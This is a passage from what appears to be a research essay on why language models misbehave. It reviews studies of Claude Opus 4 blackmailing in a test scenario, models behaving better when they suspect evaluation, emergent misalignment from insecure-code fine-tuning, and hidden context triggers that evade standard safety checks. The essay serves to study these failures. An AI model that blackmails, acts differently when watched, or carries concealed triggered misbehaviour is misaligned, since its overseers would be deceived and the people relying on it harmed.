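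One such route is suspicion of a test. A model that reads the name Claude in a strange scenario may be more likely to suspect that Anthropic is testing it, and such suspicions seem to matter a lot. In 2025, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario asking Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Opus 4 called the situation real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It called it an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In the remaining 13.8% it gave no verdict. Even if it had blackmailed in every one of these, the overall rate would have been

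0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 + 0.138 ≈ 0.30

Without the notice, the rate was at least 86%. If the name Claude raised a similar suspicion, that suspicion could reduce misbehaviour without changing the persona.

An unfamiliar name might also make the scenario look more like fiction, so the model treats sabotage as part of a plot. Or training may have linked good behaviour to the word "Claude" itself, without creating anything as general as a character. Using several random names reduces the risk that one name has bad associations, but it doesn't rule out these possibilities, because they concern what is special about the name Claude.

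Researchers could separate the effects of the name and the persona by testing two more prompts. One would say that Alex is the company's name for Anthropic's model Claude. The other would give the name Claude to an unrelated system. If the persona matters and the name does not, the model should behave better with the first prompt than with the second. Researchers could also look for an internal state that distinguishes the Claude character from others, then measure the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)) by copying that state from a run with the name Claude into a run with another name. If sabotage fell almost to the rate seen under the name Claude, the persona would account for most of the name's effect.

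Even then, the result would be evidence about the mechanism, not its origin. Suppose a faulty reward had made the model ruthless in all agent tasks, and safety training had suppressed this only when the model was acting as Claude. Changing the name would then have the same effect as if the ruthlessness had come from science fiction.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

A decisive experiment would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without stories about misbehaving AIs, then give both the same later training and the blackmail test. A third model could train on text that keeps those stories but omits accounts of human blackmail, which would test one of the essay's alternative explanations. Each model would learn from its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the comparison would include any effect the stories had through those answers.

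Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model used ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-human beings. The remaining two used ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly. The test questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers based the artificial documents on some of these questions but not on others.

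| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that such text can affect a model's behaviour. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining documents, including neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the highest rates in the table don't indicate a strong preference for misbehaviour.

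All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs. The model given extra documents about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Timing also matters, because adding the documents only near the end of pretraining could produce a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

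A summary on the Alignment Forum, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports a result that fits the idea that models fall back on their pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning made models more misaligned if they had seen extra negative text about AI, and more aligned if they had seen only positive text about AI.

Tice and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run for each version, so chance differences between runs may have affected the smaller gaps. Their models were also too weak to work as agents. The models instead chose between two written options, which is very different from finding an affair in a company's email and deciding to exploit it.

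### Adding the documents to a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that did include blackmail. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs. A third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

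On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model trained on text about good AIs behaved best, followed by the model trained on text about bad AIs, then the one trained on neither. On tests of agents, which covered rule-breaking and cheating at coding tasks, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

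If more stories about bad AIs always meant more blackmail, the second model should have blackmailed most often. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the models. The third model also received less training, so a fairer comparison would have trained it on an equal amount of unrelated text. Adding stories to a model already trained on thousands of them may have little effect, even if removing them all would have a large one. The experiment therefore weakens Anthropic's claim about stories but does not refute it.

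Blackmail was also the only chat-based test on which the models did not improve during reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that a model won't learn to avoid blackmail unless its training covers something similar. But the rewards were for mathematics, coding and reasoning, so the result is also consistent with the second explanation, that training for ability helps sustain the behaviour.

Later training can strongly affect how a model acts on what it has learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the charter and the lowest price later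 conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often.

Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once, and their invented world is much simpler than Claude's training. Still, their result makes it harder to rule out the first two explanations for Claude's blackmail. Even if nearly all of Claude 4's later training was sound, a few examples that rewarded ruthless behaviour might have influenced the model more than a much larger body of pretraining text. An investigator would have to search for such examples and retrain without them, because their effect would not show up in the model's stated values or the average quality of the rewards.

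## Fine-tuned models that misbehave only in certain contexts

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of bad examples can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

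The researchers supplied the bad examples themselves, so we know where the failure came from but still have to explain how it works. In a control experiment, they kept the same code in the training data but had the users ask for flawed examples for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggested that the intention behind the code mattered. But this contrast doesn't appear in every model. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version.

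### Bad characters or similar questions

One explanation is that models learn to represent bad personas during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens one of them. Nadaf looked for such a persona in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, then derived a small set of directions from the differences between its internal states. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have prevented misalignment by blocking learning in general.

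*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found single features with similarly strong effects. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The web pages that activated such features most strongly often contained stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. As with Claude's blackmail, finding related stories in web text doesn't establish that they caused the behaviour.

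In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal states to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 at the best layer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise reports that misalignment is usually strongest when the test task matches the training task. A complete switch to an evil character should affect questions more evenly. However, a persona could still be more active near the examples that strengthened it, so these results don't rule one out.

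*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as contested, partly because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

### Three remedies that hid the problem

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent emergent misalignment. They mixed the bad examples with good ones, trained the model on good answers afterwards, or added an instruction to the training prompts that permitted the bad behaviour. The last method, called inoculation prompting, is based on the idea that a model can learn to misbehave on request without becoming worse in general.

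All three made models look safe, or nearly so, on the standard questions. Misaligned answers returned when the prompt resembled the bad examples or the permission:

| Remedy | Model and bad examples | Trigger | Ordinary prompts | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in good examples | GPT-4o, poisonous recipes for fish dishes (20% of the data) | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
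| Mixing in good examples | GPT-4o, insecure code (20%) | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing in good examples | GPT-4.1, insecure code (20%) | The same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good answers afterwards | GPT-4o, insecure code | The same instruction | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Permission in the prompts | GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | A statement that the request is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

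Later training nearly removed the problem. The 0.41% amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400, if it rests on eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs. But such recoveries can depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad examples could misalign the model again.

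Permission given during training had the least predictable effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not. In another experiment, the bad examples were answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the permission was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. With that instruction, the trained models almost always gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% for models trained without any permission. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

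These experiments may overstate the risk in commercial training. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for Claude, and its researchers reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning, and both features reduced misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. With the permission in the prompt, misalignment was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training answers for DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered misalignment from 6.3% to 3.1%.

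### How a context becomes a trigger

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute the triggers to misleading correlations that the model learns from its training data. If every prompt about medicine in the training data has a bad answer, and none of the good examples mention medicine, the model can learn to misbehave whenever medicine comes up. General safety data doesn't correct this, because it never pairs the context with a good answer.

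They tested the explanation by changing the data and keeping the objective fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice and added general safety examples equal to 20% of that data. In one version, half of the safety examples were copies of the other half with a sentence from the bad data attached, such as a description of the user's situation. The answers stayed the same. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions that followed a sentence about the relevant subject:

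| Safety examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half are plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half are copies with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half are copies with a sentence from the bad data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last row supports the explanation, and the plain copies rule out repetition as the cause. The effect of the everyday sentences is harder to explain, because they closed about three quarters of the gap even though such sentences had rarely triggered misbehaviour. Perhaps the model had partly learned to react to any description of a situation, or perhaps these examples taught it to attend to the request itself.

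Benign training examples can also help create a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to speak German produced lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that a model without the German instruction had written for other users, the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for equally long on the first lists alone had no effect.

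The same thing happened with misbehaviour. In the bad examples, the prompt permitted exploiting a grading rule and the answer did so. When all 970 training examples were bad, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers under that prompt were misaligned, close to the original model's 4.3%. When only 20% were bad and the rest were good answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%. These are the highest rates reached during each training run, so the final models may have behaved somewhat better.

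Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple statistical reason. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, and the model attributes the behaviour mainly to the task because it is the more prominent of the two. Good examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. In their regression model, the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation is

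L = 1 / (1 + c/n_b + c/(a + q × n_g))

Here n_b and n_g are the numbers of bad and good examples, and q is the similarity between the good and bad tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and identical tasks (q = 1), the formula gives:

| Bad examples | Good examples | Strength of the triggered behaviour |
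|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 2,500 | 100,000 | 62% |

Removing half of the bad examples from the third row lowers the strength by less than a fifth, while removing all the good ones nearly eliminates it. The effect therefore need not be proportional to the number of examples removed. In a real case, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment under the Python instruction only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

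A training-data ablation could also mislead an auditor about which examples caused the behaviour. In the experiment with German, neither set of lists had any effect alone, so the whole 72-point effect comes from their interaction. Removing either set would prevent the behaviour, and an auditor who tested only the suspicious lists would conclude they were harmless. The regression model doesn't explain some results, including why enough bad examples sometimes produced the behaviour without any good ones.

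### Separate effects for separate contexts

An average over all prompts can make a conditional failure look negligible. Suppose, as an invented example, that X is 1 for a model fine-tuned on insecure code and 0 for the original, and that the mediator M is a persona-like internal state. In the original model, M is never active and no answers are harmful. In the fine-tuned model, M is active in 1% of ordinary runs and 40% of runs with a coding instruction. When M is active, half of the fine-tuned model's answers are harmful. When M is inactive, 4% are harmful in runs with a coding instruction and none are in ordinary runs.

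| Prompts | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Total natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| With a coding instruction | 22.4 points | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| A test set that is 95% ordinary | 1.6 points | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Testing only ordinary prompts would show almost no effect through the persona and no direct effect. The mixed test set would show a small problem but not where it occurs. Researchers therefore need to estimate direct and indirect effects separately for each context. They could give both models the same prompt and copy the state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, as in patching between checkpoints.

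Whether a fine-tuned model appears misaligned also depends on which behaviour is measured. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. After training on insecure code, the models averaged no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their answers became more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the standard questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one behaviour.

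Finding the right contexts is difficult without the training data. Dubiński and colleagues knew to mention fishing because they had written the recipes. A developer with access to the data could search for features that appear mainly with bad answers and use them in test prompts. An outsider has to guess, and the Hitler experiment suggests that some triggers would be very hard to guess.

### When a data problem acts like sabotage

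A fine-tuned model with a hostile persona would belong in the upper right cell of the table of mechanisms and origins. Tracing its failure to insecure code would show a developer which training examples to change, but it would not rule out sabotage or show that the harm is limited to code.

Value-driven sabotage also requires the model to know, to some degree, that its work departs from the request. Dubiński and colleagues mention a study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which emergently misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, then lowered those ratings after corrective training. This suggests that the models represent something about their own conduct. But a general self-assessment doesn't show that a model knew about a particular flaw in a program while writing it.

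A model can also seem to have learned a bad value when the cause is narrower. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on acceptable advice about selecting animals by sex for breeding. On questions about equality between men and women, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The models still behaved almost normally on broad tests of misalignment, and the researchers found that the two kinds of question had similar internal representations. The models seem to have carried a habit from one subject to another, though someone who saw only the answers about equality might conclude that they had become sexist. No filter for bad examples would have caught the training data, because the advice in it was acceptable.

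### Could this explain DeepSeek-R1?

CrowdStrike suggested that political training caused emergent misalignment in R1, which then led the model to write bad code. This reverses the original finding, in which bad code caused the misalignment. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to judge whether its suggestion was right.

Conditional misalignment makes this somewhat more plausible, because it shows that broad misbehaviour can depend on context. If names such as Falun Gong appeared in R1's training mainly beside hostile or evasive answers, they could act as triggers, as the fishing trip did. DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from the same company, also became conditionally misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues trained it on a mixture containing insecure code or bad security advice. But the bad examples in their data were flawed code or harmful advice, so the result doesn't show whether politically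 slanted answers can have the same effect on code.

CrowdStrike tested only coding, so the most useful evidence would come from other tasks with the same triggers. Researchers could ask R1 for bookkeeping, medical advice or legal help for Tibetan clients and for similar clients elsewhere, then have experts grade the answers without seeing the client's name. Harmful errors across these tasks would support the explanation, but short or evasive answers would not, since ordinary censorship could produce them. If R1 did worse only on code, poor training examples near the names would be a more likely cause, though Bakman and colleagues' results show that political training could also have spread to just one subject.

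If the harm did spread, researchers could test for a common mechanism by finding an internal state that accompanies bad advice for Tibetan clients and copying it into coding runs for neutral clients. If R1 then wrote more insecure code, that would suggest that one disposition affects both tasks. The researchers would also need to show that the state doesn't reduce the quality of everything R1 writes.

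To test the proposed origin, researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same politically sensitive questions, one with answers that follow the Chinese government's line and the other with neutral answers. Neither set would contain code, and both copies would also train on the same ordinary data. If the first copy then wrote less secure code only for the named clients, training on the political answers would be sufficient to cause the behavior in that model.

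Examining R1's internal states for traces of its political training may not help much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could often identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning by comparing the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. Mixing other data into the fine-tuning mostly removed these traces, and DeepSeek presumably trained R1 on a wide mixture.
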